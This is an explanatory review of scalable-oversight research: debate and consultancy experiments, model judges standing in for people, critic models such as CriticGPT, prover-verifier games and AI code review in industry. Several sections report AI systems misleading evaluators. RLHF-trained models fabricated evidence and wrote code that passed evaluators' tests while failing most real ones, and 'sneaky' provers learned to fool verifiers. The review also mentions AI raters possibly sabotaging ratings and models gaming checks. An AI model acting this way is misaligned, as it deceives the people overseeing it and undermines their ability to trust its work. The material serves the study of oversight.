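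Jain and colleagues still expect people to be needed, for two reasons. First, AI abilities are uneven, so people may remain better at particular kinds of case even in fields where they are worse on average. The fact-checking results support this for one model from 2024, but give little evidence of how long it will last. Second, an AI rater might deliberately sabotage its ratings, and society has much more experience of guarding against dishonest people than against dishonest AI. This second argument does not require people to be more accurate than the AI on average, because an independent check can be worth having if it catches errors that the AI would hide.

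Jain and colleagues' third reason, the most disputed, is that human preferences define a set of cases on which people are by definition more accurate than AI. One objection is that people are often poor judges of their own values, and that their verdicts change with how an argument is framed or what they have recently read. The researchers reply that an action cannot be in line with human values if no one would endorse it even after careful thought, so people must remain the source of information about those values. They do not claim that any random group of people will describe its values correctly.

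Critics can accept that and still doubt that people must take part in each decision. A capable enough AI could predict what a committee would say about a proposal and act on the prediction. If the prediction were accurate, the committee would not need to meet, and nobody could manipulate its members. On this view, developers should try to learn a description of human values that allows for people's inconsistency, instead of trying to make people's judgements more accurate.

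The reply is a strong one, but it relies on the prediction being accurate, and someone would have to check that by comparing predictions with the decisions of real committees. That would still take human judgement, though perhaps much less. The argument from values also covers only part of oversight. Officials have a special authority to say what the ministry wants from its training scheme, because that is a question about values. But an AI may know better than they do whether dropping people with no recorded wage inflated the estimate, which is a question of fact.

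### When questioning one model can work

People in the chat experiment had no reliable way to judge from a conversation whether to accept an answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, describes conditions under which they could. The model makes a claim that stays fixed. In each round, the person chooses something to check and the model supplies the details. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. They reject it if a check fails or they run out of rounds.

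Each check must have a known minimum chance of failing if the claim is false, whatever the model says. Suppose the model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the organiser picks one of the schedule's requirements at random and compares it with the room and speaker records, the chance of exposing a bad schedule is at least one divided by the number of requirements, however well the model argues. Questions that only ask for clarification may help the organiser understand, but they do not count as evidence.

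Much of the research in the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues does not meet this condition. Finding nothing that contradicts the AI counts as a passed check only if the search had a known chance of finding a contradiction. Looking up a Lojban verb in a dictionary comes closer to meeting it, because the definition might show that the AI's translation is wrong, and the AI does not control the dictionary.

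The other conditions are that the person must do each check correctly often enough, and have enough time and attention for all the required checks. More checks make it more likely that a false claim will be caught, but also that a true claim will fail by mistake. For example, suppose a bad schedule breaks a quarter of its requirements, and the organiser has a 2% chance of misreading the result of each check, independently of the others.

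| Number of checks that must all pass | Chance of accepting the bad schedule | Chance of rejecting a sound schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 10% |
| 10 | 5% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 33% |

If the organiser can tolerate a 5% risk of accepting a bad schedule and a 20% risk of rejecting a sound one, ten checks are enough and twenty are too many. If the organiser's error rate were 5% per check, ten checks would reject a sound schedule 40% of the time, and no number of checks would stay within both limits.

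Smaller checks can help because people perform them more reliably. Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical example in which five small random checks meet both targets, while redoing the whole calculation with the same effort does not. But they assumed the figures for how demanding each task is, and their tests involved no people. In simulations where a second model did the checking, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the others for some pairs of models but not all.

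The official with the wage study could use this kind of check to find the missing people. She could pick 30 participants at random from the original records and look for each of them in the cleaned data. If the agent had dropped 10% of all participants, she would have a 96% chance of finding at least one missing person, however convincing its report was. She would then need to decide whether the missing people distort the estimate, which a random lookup can't settle. She could ask the agent, but its explanation would count as evidence only if she could test it.

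## Contested claims judged by people and by models standing in for them

The judges in the story debates almost always started without an opinion, unlike most people who oversee real work. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate still works when judges already hold strong beliefs about the topic. They then had AI models judge the same claims, so their results are also evidence about whether models can replace people in such experiments.

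### Judges with beliefs about COVID-19

The claims came from a collection of statements about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o screened them for difficulty and realism, and the researchers then picked 121. One was about whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Someone who is sure that masks work could still get a claim like this wrong.

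The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks do not work.

Judges first marked each claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with GPT-4o for three rounds and answered again. The discussion was either a debate between two copies of the model or a consultancy, in which one copy argued for a randomly assigned answer. Judges could question the AI but could not open its sources, which included both misinformation and reliable pages. Each session took about 11 minutes, and the analysis covers 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

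| Judges | Correct before and after consultancy (%) | Correct before and after debate (%) | Debate's final advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4 → 55.9 | 64.2 → 71.1 | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 59.3 → 64.3 | 62.0 → 69.0 | 4.7 |
| All | 61.4 → 60.0 | 63.2 → 70.1 | 10.1 |

Treating every session as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16 points for the overall advantage, but the real uncertainty is larger because the same 68 people produced all the sessions. The advantage among sceptics could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

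Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate's advantage over consultancy is greatest for people with mainstream beliefs. This difference comes from consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, while debate raised both groups' accuracy by seven points. The difference is uncertain, since a statistical test of whether debate's advantage depended on the judge's beliefs was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

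Counted by session, mainstream judges ended up right 29% of the time when the consultant argued for the false answer, compared with 47% for sceptics. With an honest consultant, the figures were 86% and 82%. One possible explanation is that people who distrust official advice are also slower to trust an AI, but the experiment did not test this.

Debate's main advantage over consultancy was that fewer judges abandoned correct answers. Among judges who were initially at least 70% confident in the correct answer, 13% switched to the wrong one after a debate and 27% after a consultancy. Among those who were initially at least 70% confident in a wrong answer, 33% switched to the correct one after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that was not statistically significant.

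Debate also improved judges' calibration, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between a judge's confidence, written as a fraction, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always says 50% would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debates and worse after consultancies. In both protocols, they were most overconfident when they were more than 80% sure.

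A second measure was how far each judge's confidence moved towards the truth. After debates, it moved about 15 points towards the truth in both groups. After consultancies, it moved 13 points away from the truth among mainstream judges and 7 points towards it among sceptics, though the sceptics' shift may be due to chance.

The design favoured debate in one respect, because the researchers did not randomly assign judges to the two formats. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their accuracy before the discussion was less than two points higher, so they did not know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at questioning an AI.

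As in the story experiments, the result depends on how often the consultant lies. Judges were right in 84% of sessions with an honest consultant and 37% with a dishonest one, so consultancy would match debate's average accuracy if the consultant were honest about 70% of the time. Debate still gives an AI system more reason to be honest. By the measure used for the story experiments, the reward for honesty exceeds the reward for dishonesty by 0.40 in debate and 0.21 in consultancy. The differences were much larger in Michael and colleagues' story experiments (0.68 and 0.48), where the debaters could prove their quotations were genuine.

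The version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, adds claims about climate change to those about COVID-19. It reports that debate's advantage for human judges was 4 to 10 percentage points across the two topics. The advantage on COVID-19 claims was 10 points, so the advantage on climate claims seems to have been much smaller.

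### What more accurate model judges show

In the second part of the study, models replaced the human judges. Some versions of GPT-4o received a persona based on a real participant, with that person's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19.

| Judge | Correct after debate (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, without a persona | 70.7 |
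| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters did not know | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters knew | 78.5 |

In the abstract, Rahman and colleagues compare the 78.5% with the 70.1% for people. In the 78.5% condition, the debaters could tailor their arguments to the judge, which they could not do with the human participants. The 77.3% is a closer comparison, and it is still significantly higher than the human figure.

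This is evidence that a model can judge checkable health claims more accurately than lay people. The researchers also suggest that such judges could supervise the most advanced AI systems. But GPT-4o was judging debates between copies of itself, and oversight is hardest when the judge is less capable than the debaters. Qwen2.5-7B is closer to that situation, and it was no more accurate than people.

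Giving GPT-4o the characteristics of the real participants moved its accuracy away from theirs. The participants were right 70% of the time, and a faithful imitation would be right about as often, so the result does not show that a model with a persona judges like the person it imitates.

Rahman and colleagues also measured how often GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the person who had judged the same claim under the same protocol. After debates, the two agreed in 67.9% of cases without a persona and 66.1% with one. If these figures and the accuracies above describe the same sessions, together they show roughly how the two judges' mistakes overlapped.

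| Out of 100 debates | GPT-4o without a persona | GPT-4o with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 54 | 57 |
| Only the person wrong | 16 | 21 |
| Only the model wrong | 16 | 13 |
| Both wrong | 14 | 9 |

People were wrong in 30 of the 100 debates. GPT-4o made nearly half of the same mistakes without a persona, but fewer than a third with one. If the mistakes were unrelated, about nine would still overlap without a persona and about seven with one. The persona therefore made GPT-4o more accurate but a worse substitute for a human judge.

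In consultancies, personas had the opposite effect on agreement, raising it from 52.2% to 64.7%. Validating personas only on consultancies would have wrongly suggested that they were reliable for debates.

If one model plays all 68 judges, their majority vote is not equivalent to a vote by 68 people, because it still contains every error the model makes regardless of persona.

### Experiments with model judges alone

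Much of the recent evidence about debate comes from experiments in which models do all the judging. Models are cheap, can read thousands of transcripts, and let researchers vary the judge's ability in ways they cannot with people.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger ones on a wide range of tasks, including hidden stories, mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a consultant is assigned to argue for each answer in turn, and with the judge answering alone. Debate helped most when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. When the judge could see everything, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and sometimes left the judge less accurate than answering alone. The models are now old, but researchers running later experiments have had to explain the same pattern.

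The gap in ability between judge and debater also matters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues) measured that gap in Elo points across four games. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate had the highest success rate of the four at any fixed gap, but success fell in every game as the system under oversight became stronger.

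#### One critique does most of the work

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see the whole task. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer and defended it. A critic, another copy of the same model, decided whether it agreed and argued for its view. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The consultancy baseline had no critic. No model had to defend an answer it believed was wrong.

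The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. Each F1 score combines the share of those answers the judge identifies with how often the judge is right when applying that label. A judge therefore cannot score well by approving everything.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's gain in macro-F1 (points) | Share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
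|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

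Debate helped where the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. With the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critic. Because both conditions failed together in those pairs, the five pairs cannot show which one matters more.

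Where debate worked, it made judges 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong answer and hardly more likely to reject a right one. For training, reducing wrong approvals is more useful than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong answer rewards the reasoning that led to it.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges of full debates in 94% to 99% of cases. If people behave the same way, a human judge could skip most of the transcript. This result covers only judging, and later rounds may still matter in training, because a debater who expects a reply has more reason to avoid claims the other side can refute.

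Letting the critic agree also avoids a problem that Elasky and Nakasako found in debates where two models each defended their own program. When both programs were wrong, a model judge reached the right verdict only 11% of the time, compared with 62% in consultancies. The judge apparently treated the debate as if one of the two confident opponents had to be right. One side is always right in a debate over a true-or-false claim about COVID-19, but two analyses of the same wage data can both be wrong.

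#### Asking the debaters to agree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models collaborate rather than argue as opponents. Two models that disagree look for the specific point on which their answers diverge, examine the evidence for it, and may change their answers. The judge sees the discussion and gives a final answer after at most five turns.

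The test used 620 very hard multiple-choice questions, most at graduate level, on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker models. The table shows averages over two pairs of strong models, the two judges and three question sets.

| Method | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6 |
| Debate | 49.2 |
| Double consultancy (a separate case for each answer, with no replies) | 57.0 |
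| Disagreement resolution | 62.1 |
| Always accepting the answer of the better model in each pair | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations. But someone who knew which of the two models was usually better would have done slightly better than disagreement resolution by always accepting that model's answer. Letting the models reply to each other in a debate was also worse than showing the judge two independent cases.

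The judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed very little, since the two models agreed in at least 96% of cases and it accepted their shared answer in 605 out of 607. Most of the mistakes were therefore wrong answers that both models had come to accept, which Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps. The researchers assume that the models are trying to be honest. A judge that accepts every agreement would offer no protection against models willing to deceive.

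An experiment could show whether people do any better by having some participants read discussions that end in a correct agreement and others read discussions that end in a false one. If people accepted both equally often, they would in effect be providing no oversight.

#### The choice of judge can change the winner

Researchers use these experiments to decide which protocols to develop, and the results can depend on the judge they choose. When Jiang and colleagues compared judges of different ability, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate led by about three points with the stronger ones. In the programming debates, a critic helped one Qwen judge but had no effect on a smaller one.

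People are hard to place on this scale. A lay judge may know less chemistry than a small model, yet be quicker to notice that a debater has dodged a question. If checking a critic's objection would take an hour, the lay judge may also treat it as testimony, as the gpt-oss judge did. To know which model results apply to people, researchers need a way to tell which models judge as people do.

### Comparing mistakes as well as accuracy

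A model can be as accurate as people and still be a poor substitute for human judges, because it may misjudge different debates. Suppose people and two models each misjudge 30 out of 100 debates, but the first model shares 25 of its mistakes with people and the second shares only five. Training rewards a debater for whatever persuades the judge. A debater trained against the second model would therefore mostly learn tricks that do not work on people, and researchers would not find out which tricks mislead human judges.

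A more informative test gives people and models the same items and asks whether they go wrong on the same ones. Raw agreement is hard to interpret, because two accurate judges will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Here A is the share of items on which the person and the model are both right or both wrong. E is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. If people have accuracy h and the model has accuracy m, E = hm + (1 − h)(1 − m). A κ of 0 means mistakes coincide as often as chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means they always coincide.

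For the COVID-19 debates, GPT-4o without a persona has an E of 58% and an A of 67.9%, which gives a κ of about 0.24. Adding a persona lowers κ to between 0.12 and 0.13, roughly halving the resemblance by this measure, even though accuracy alone suggested an improvement.

Whether 0.24 is low depends on the score between two people who judge the same debates. If that score is only 0.25, the model is about as good a substitute for a person as another person would be. If it is 0.6, the model fails to reproduce most of the mistakes that people share. Experimenters therefore need several people to judge each item. Their judgements also show which items most people get wrong. If a model standing in for people gets those items right, the experiment will miss the systematic errors that are most important for oversight to catch.

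Rahman and colleagues held nearly four times as many debates as there were claims, so different people must have judged some of the same claims. Their released data would allow a first estimate of how often different people misjudge the same claim, though a rough one, because each judge asked different questions and so read different arguments. A clean comparison of people with models would require both to read the same finished transcripts.

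The experimenters should also search for arguments that fool the model and show them to people, then search for arguments that fool people and show them to the model. A model and a person may make similar mistakes on ordinary transcripts, but training will steer debaters towards unusual transcripts. If the arguments that fool the model don't fool people, a debater trained with that model as judge could look dangerous when it is not. It is worse if people are fooled by arguments that the model always rejects, because tests with the model as judge would not reveal that a debater could mislead people.

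A model that makes different mistakes from people could still be good enough for choosing between protocols if it ranks them as people do. In the COVID-19 study, debate beat consultancy with every kind of judge, but its advantage was 19 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 10 with people. A study that used only that model would have made the benefit look almost twice as large as it was with people.

Researchers have collected some of the necessary data. Shi and colleagues measured how closely people's mistakes match a model's, but for judgements made without a debate. Khan's and Carro's teams had both people and models judge debates, but comparing their accuracy does not show whether they made the same mistakes. *Debatable Intelligence*, a 2025 comparison of human and model ratings on more than 600 debate speeches, found that larger models come close to individual people's judgements in some respects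 but differ substantially in their overall pattern of judging. The ratings measure speech quality, which lacks the kind of ground truth that a factual claim has.

No published experiment seems to have compared the mistakes that several people and a model make when judging the same fixed debates with known answers. Such an experiment would not be expensive. If five people each judged 200 debates at 11 minutes per debate, the work would take about 183 hours. At $16 an hour, the rate that Rahman and colleagues paid for their screening survey, the judges would cost about $2,900.

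## Critics that help people check code and other model outputs

Critique is the protocol closest to everyday use. Training a model on people's unaided approval can make its mistakes harder to see, so developers have a practical reason to give raters a critic.

### What happens when approval is the reward

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could judge the outputs of two small language models before and after training. One model answered two-option questions from QuALITY and argued for its answers. The 35 evaluators could read the passage but had only three minutes per question. The other model wrote programs for problems from APPS, a collection of coding exercises. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and could write tests and run the code.

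| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training (%) | Wrong outputs accepted after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model based on people's verdicts on similar answers | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Training raised evaluators' overall approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the models more accurate. Carelessness does not explain the gap, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

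The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and avoided the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. Its wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator thought of. In one example, a program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

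The programming experiment only simulated RLHF, because its reward used no human ratings. Evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with an evaluator's verdicts almost as well (0.59) as a second evaluator's verdicts did (0.63). When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The cause therefore seems to be the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

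Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the wrong programs with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Similar detectors had almost perfectly identified a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but this detector did little better than chance on errors that arose on their own. Critics have a similar problem, since researchers often train and test them on flaws that people planted.

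### How much critics help people find

In an early test, Saunders and colleagues asked people to list every flaw they could find in short summaries. Some people also saw eight critiques written by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. With this help, people found about 50% more flaws without taking noticeably longer. They criticised 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% without help.

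To test whether people were simply accepting false criticisms, the researchers had some writers hide a flaw in a summary and later check whether others had found it. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The share of criticisms that the writers judged valid hardly changed, at 71% with help and 73% without. But because people made more criticisms with help, valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the published averages imply that invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

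The critics also left some flaws unmentioned. Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model could tell good answers from bad ones with how well it could explain what was wrong. They found no clear sign that this gap narrowed in larger models. A critic may therefore rate an answer as poor without identifying a flaw that the person can check.

#### Training a critic on planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that OpenAI trained to review code.

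1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They were asked to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts.
2. The same contractors rated several critiques of the altered code. They knew what the bug was, so they could easily see which critiques had found it.
3. OpenAI used these ratings to train the critic with RLHF.
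4. When reviewing new code, the system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose one by its predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it commented on.

Planted bugs make the ratings more reliable. Without a known bug to refer to, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better.

Rewarding a critic for finding flaws can encourage it to invent them. A list of ten possible problems is more likely to include the planted bug than a list of three. The rater can confirm in seconds that the planted bug is on the list, but may need much longer to show that an obscure claim about a software library is false. Most of the training code also contained a bug, so the critic had little practice reviewing correct code.

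OpenAI told its contractors to prefer accurate and concise critiques, which seems to have helped. CriticGPT produced fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than ChatGPT, though McAleese and colleagues say the rate was still quite high. People working with CriticGPT produced fewer than CriticGPT alone, and people working without it produced the fewest. Raising the bonus for extra comments made critiques more complete but also added false claims. The researchers do not know which balance would produce the best training data.

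#### More bugs found, but not clearly better verdicts

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Some didn't know the library involved, and they made fewer comments overall. McAleese and colleagues think some people could outperform the models.

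The team also used natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a contractor had noticed. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on this code, compared with more than 80% for planted bugs. By design, the natural set leaves out bugs that people overlook, which are the ones they most need a critic to find.

People who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted its comments and less often added new ones, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

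The one direct test did not confirm the expectation that finding more bugs leads to better verdicts. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution from two attempts at a hard programming problem, without running any code. Critiques did not help them significantly. Leike, a co-author, later called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". The team had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a working solution to each problem but gave the critic only one attempt at each review, which may have been too little to find such subtle bugs.

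CriticGPT also flagged problems in ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. People who read its critiques agreed in 24% of these cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked supposedly flawless answers down that far only 6% of the time. The gap does not measure the benefit of reading a critique, because the 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. The critiques may also have persuaded some raters to mark down good answers.

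McAleese and colleagues say the ideal experiment would train one model on ratings made with a critic's help and another on ratings made without it, and then compare the two models' code. They did not run it because of the cost. They also warn that a critic can add consistent biases of its own while removing some human ones.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also try to make the work itself easier to check, instead of helping the person who checks it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems, not for making its solutions easy to check. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unreadable, and people became slower and less accurate at judging them.

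The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The researchers instructed the prover to be either helpful or sneaky, and rewarded it for convincing the verifier of correct solutions when helpful and incorrect ones when sneaky. In each round, they trained a new verifier on a mixture that included solutions from previous rounds, so tricks that worked before should stop working.

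The judge sees one solution and has to decide whether it is right. Unlike two debaters, the helpful and sneaky versions never reply to each other.

To test whether people benefited too, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution and collected almost 16,000 judgements. Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct. Leike, who worked on both this project and CriticGPT, said he would not have expected training against such small models to carry over to people.

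However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". They suggest that a model could first work out the answer in any form and then write a separate explanation for the reader, but they did not test this.

Training also made the sneaky prover better at fooling people, according to a pilot with ten participants. This evidence is weak because participants saw the rounds in order over a month, and practice or tiredness may have affected their accuracy. If the effect is real, a sneaky prover could supply flaws for training critics that are more natural than those from contractors.

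The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked with a verifier that had used a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable with a verifier a tenth that size. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

The method also needs problems with known answers, at least during training. Nobody can look up the right answer for work like the wage study, so developers would have to hope that a habit of writing clearly carries over from mathematics.

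### Critiques of critiques

A critique can itself be too hard to check, so some researchers propose adding another layer. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and whether the pattern continues at higher levels. (Their first author is not the Wen who studied misleading answers.)

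In the first experiment, 32 people judged one another's work on exam questions. On school mathematics, people got 66.3% right when answering alone, 82.5% when they reviewed two people's answers, and 90.6% when they reviewed two such reviews. People at the last stage also saw all the earlier work, so each of their answers drew on the effort of about five people. For a fair comparison at similar effort, a majority vote among five independent answers was right 81.8% of the time, and a vote among reviews was right 86.6% of the time.

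The extra layer beat the vote among reviews by four points in mathematics. In the other four subjects, its advantage was between zero and 2.6 points. Each subject had only 64 questions, so one question is worth 1.6 points.

The same people then reviewed the work of two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and English questions that the models answered better than the people did. The table gives people's accuracy and, in brackets, the average accuracy of the AI outputs from the previous level.

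| Subject and model | Alone (%) | Reviewing AI answers (%) | Reviewing AI critiques (%) | Reviewing AI critiques of critiques (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8 | 53.1 (46.1) | 56.3 (47.7) | 54.7 (50.8) |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8 | 68.8 (63.3) | 70.3 (61.7) | 65.6 (64.1) |
| English, smaller model | 34.4 | 59.4 (52.3) | 67.2 (61.7) | 64.1 (64.8) |
| English, larger model | 34.4 | 67.2 (65.6) | 64.1 (65.6) | 71.9 (68.0) |

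People were usually more accurate than the AI outputs they reviewed. But the last level of critique lowered their accuracy in three of the four cases, and with it they never beat the AI by more than about four points. These results support one or two levels of critique more than a long chain.

Chains made up only of models show one way extra layers can fail. Qwen2.5-14B gave the right answer 98.4% of the time when both answers under review were right, but 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. If every layer comes from the same model, an error at the bottom can reach the person at the top backed by several critiques.

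### What AI companies say they use

OpenAI has published the most specific account of critics in practical use, in a post on its alignment blog. The company says it trained a code reviewer as part of two of its coding models, gpt-5-codex and gpt-5.1-codex-max. The reviewer can search the whole code base and run code, which CriticGPT could not do. OpenAI says the reviewer automatically checks every internal pull request (a proposed change to shared code).

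Trębacz (2025), an OpenAI researcher who also worked on CriticGPT, reports in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that more than 80% of developers' reactions to the model's code reviews were positive. The same model generates and reviews code, so it may miss its own errors. Trębacz also warns that developers may rely too much on the reviews and that models may learn to game the checks.

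*Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), ZenML's summary of OpenAI's work, reports that OpenAI's code review system reviews more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. Within OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

This critique is used in production to protect a company's software, which does not by itself show how the company rewards models in training. The evidence on training is less direct. Leike said in 2024 that developers use models as reward models and in constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges outputs against written principles. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said he believes that laboratories have also trained their reasoning models against the models' own critiques since OpenAI's o1. He stressed that he does not know this for certain, because he was not working at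 a laboratory in that period. In this method, a model judges the result of a task, which allows training on tasks with no automatic test. Irving expects the method to break down eventually.

Irving was less positive about debate between current models. He told 80,000 Hours that their accuracy decays after a couple of turns, whereas people can keep a debate going for hours. He gave no figures, but his account fits the finding from debates about code that almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. If he is right, most of the benefit current models can offer comes from a single critique. He expects superintelligent models not to have this limit, so researchers may learn little about long debates between stronger models from testing today's.

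All these methods assume that checking an output is easier than producing it, which some developers now doubt. *The Verification Horizon* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a blog about coding agents, reports that the Qwen team argued in June 2026 that the opposite now holds for code. Models can usually produce a working program, but reliably verifying that it does what the user intended has become harder.

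### People reviewing AI-written code

Figures from Meta show why companies are turning to automatic review. Vaughan (2026) reports in *RADAR at Meta* that lines of code per developer rose 105.9% in a year, and that AI agents were responsible for more than 80% of the growth. Each developer submitted 51% more changes, but the time available for review stayed flat, and a smaller share of changes got a timely review.

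Meta's answer was RADAR, a system that assesses the risk of each change and reviews some changes automatically. It reviewed more than 535,000 changes and approved more than 331,000. Vaughan reports that these caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of changes that people reviewed. But a system that sorts changes by risk will tend to approve the safest ones and leave the difficult ones to people. The lower rate is therefore evidence that RADAR sorts changes well, but not that it reviews them better than people do.

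AI reviewers and experts also tend to notice different things. Vaughan (2026) describes a benchmark of 200 real pull requests with 1,505 comments verified by experienced engineers. The benchmark measures how well AI reviewers' comments match the experts' using an F1 score, as in the debates about code. A specialised review tool scored 25.1% and the general coding agent Claude Code scored 11.6%, with both running on Claude 4.6 Opus. Some unmatched AI comments may be correct points that the experts missed, so a low score does not mean most of the comments were wrong.

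None of these figures measures how often a person with a critic reaches the right verdict. Positive reactions and code changes measure whether developers accept a comment, and a developer may accept a wrong one. The figures also leave out bugs that both the critic and the developer missed. A company that trained its critic on acceptance alone would repeat the mistake that made wrong answers more persuasive in the RLHF experiments.

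Companies could estimate how many bugs go unnoticed by having a person and a critic review the same code separately. Suppose the person finds 40 bugs and the critic finds 30, including 20 that the person also found. The critic has found half of the person's bugs, so if the bugs one finds don't depend on which ones the other finds, it has probably found half of all the bugs. That implies a total of 60, including ten that both missed. But if the person and the critic tend to overlook the same subtle bugs, the true total is higher, and companies can't tell how much higher from the overlap alone.

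The effects of fatigue and time pressure are also hard to judge from the experiments. Kirchner's team limited each contractor to four hours of work in total to prevent tiredness. Contractors in the CriticGPT study could spend 50 minutes on a short piece of code, while the people judging possibly misleading programs had ten minutes. Because the tasks also differed, comparing these experiments cannot show how much accuracy people lose with less time. McAleese and colleagues note that few studies follow reviewers in production over a long period.

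Rare errors are a bigger problem, because in most of these experiments a large share of the work was wrong. Suppose a critic flags 80% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones.

| Out of 1,000 changes | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 are faulty, as in a balanced experiment | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 10 are faulty | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The critic is equally good in both cases, but when faults are rare, a person using it sees about 12 false alarms for every real one and may start to dismiss them all. ZenML reports that OpenAI tuned its code reviewer to avoid false alarms to keep developers' trust, even though it catches fewer bugs as a result.

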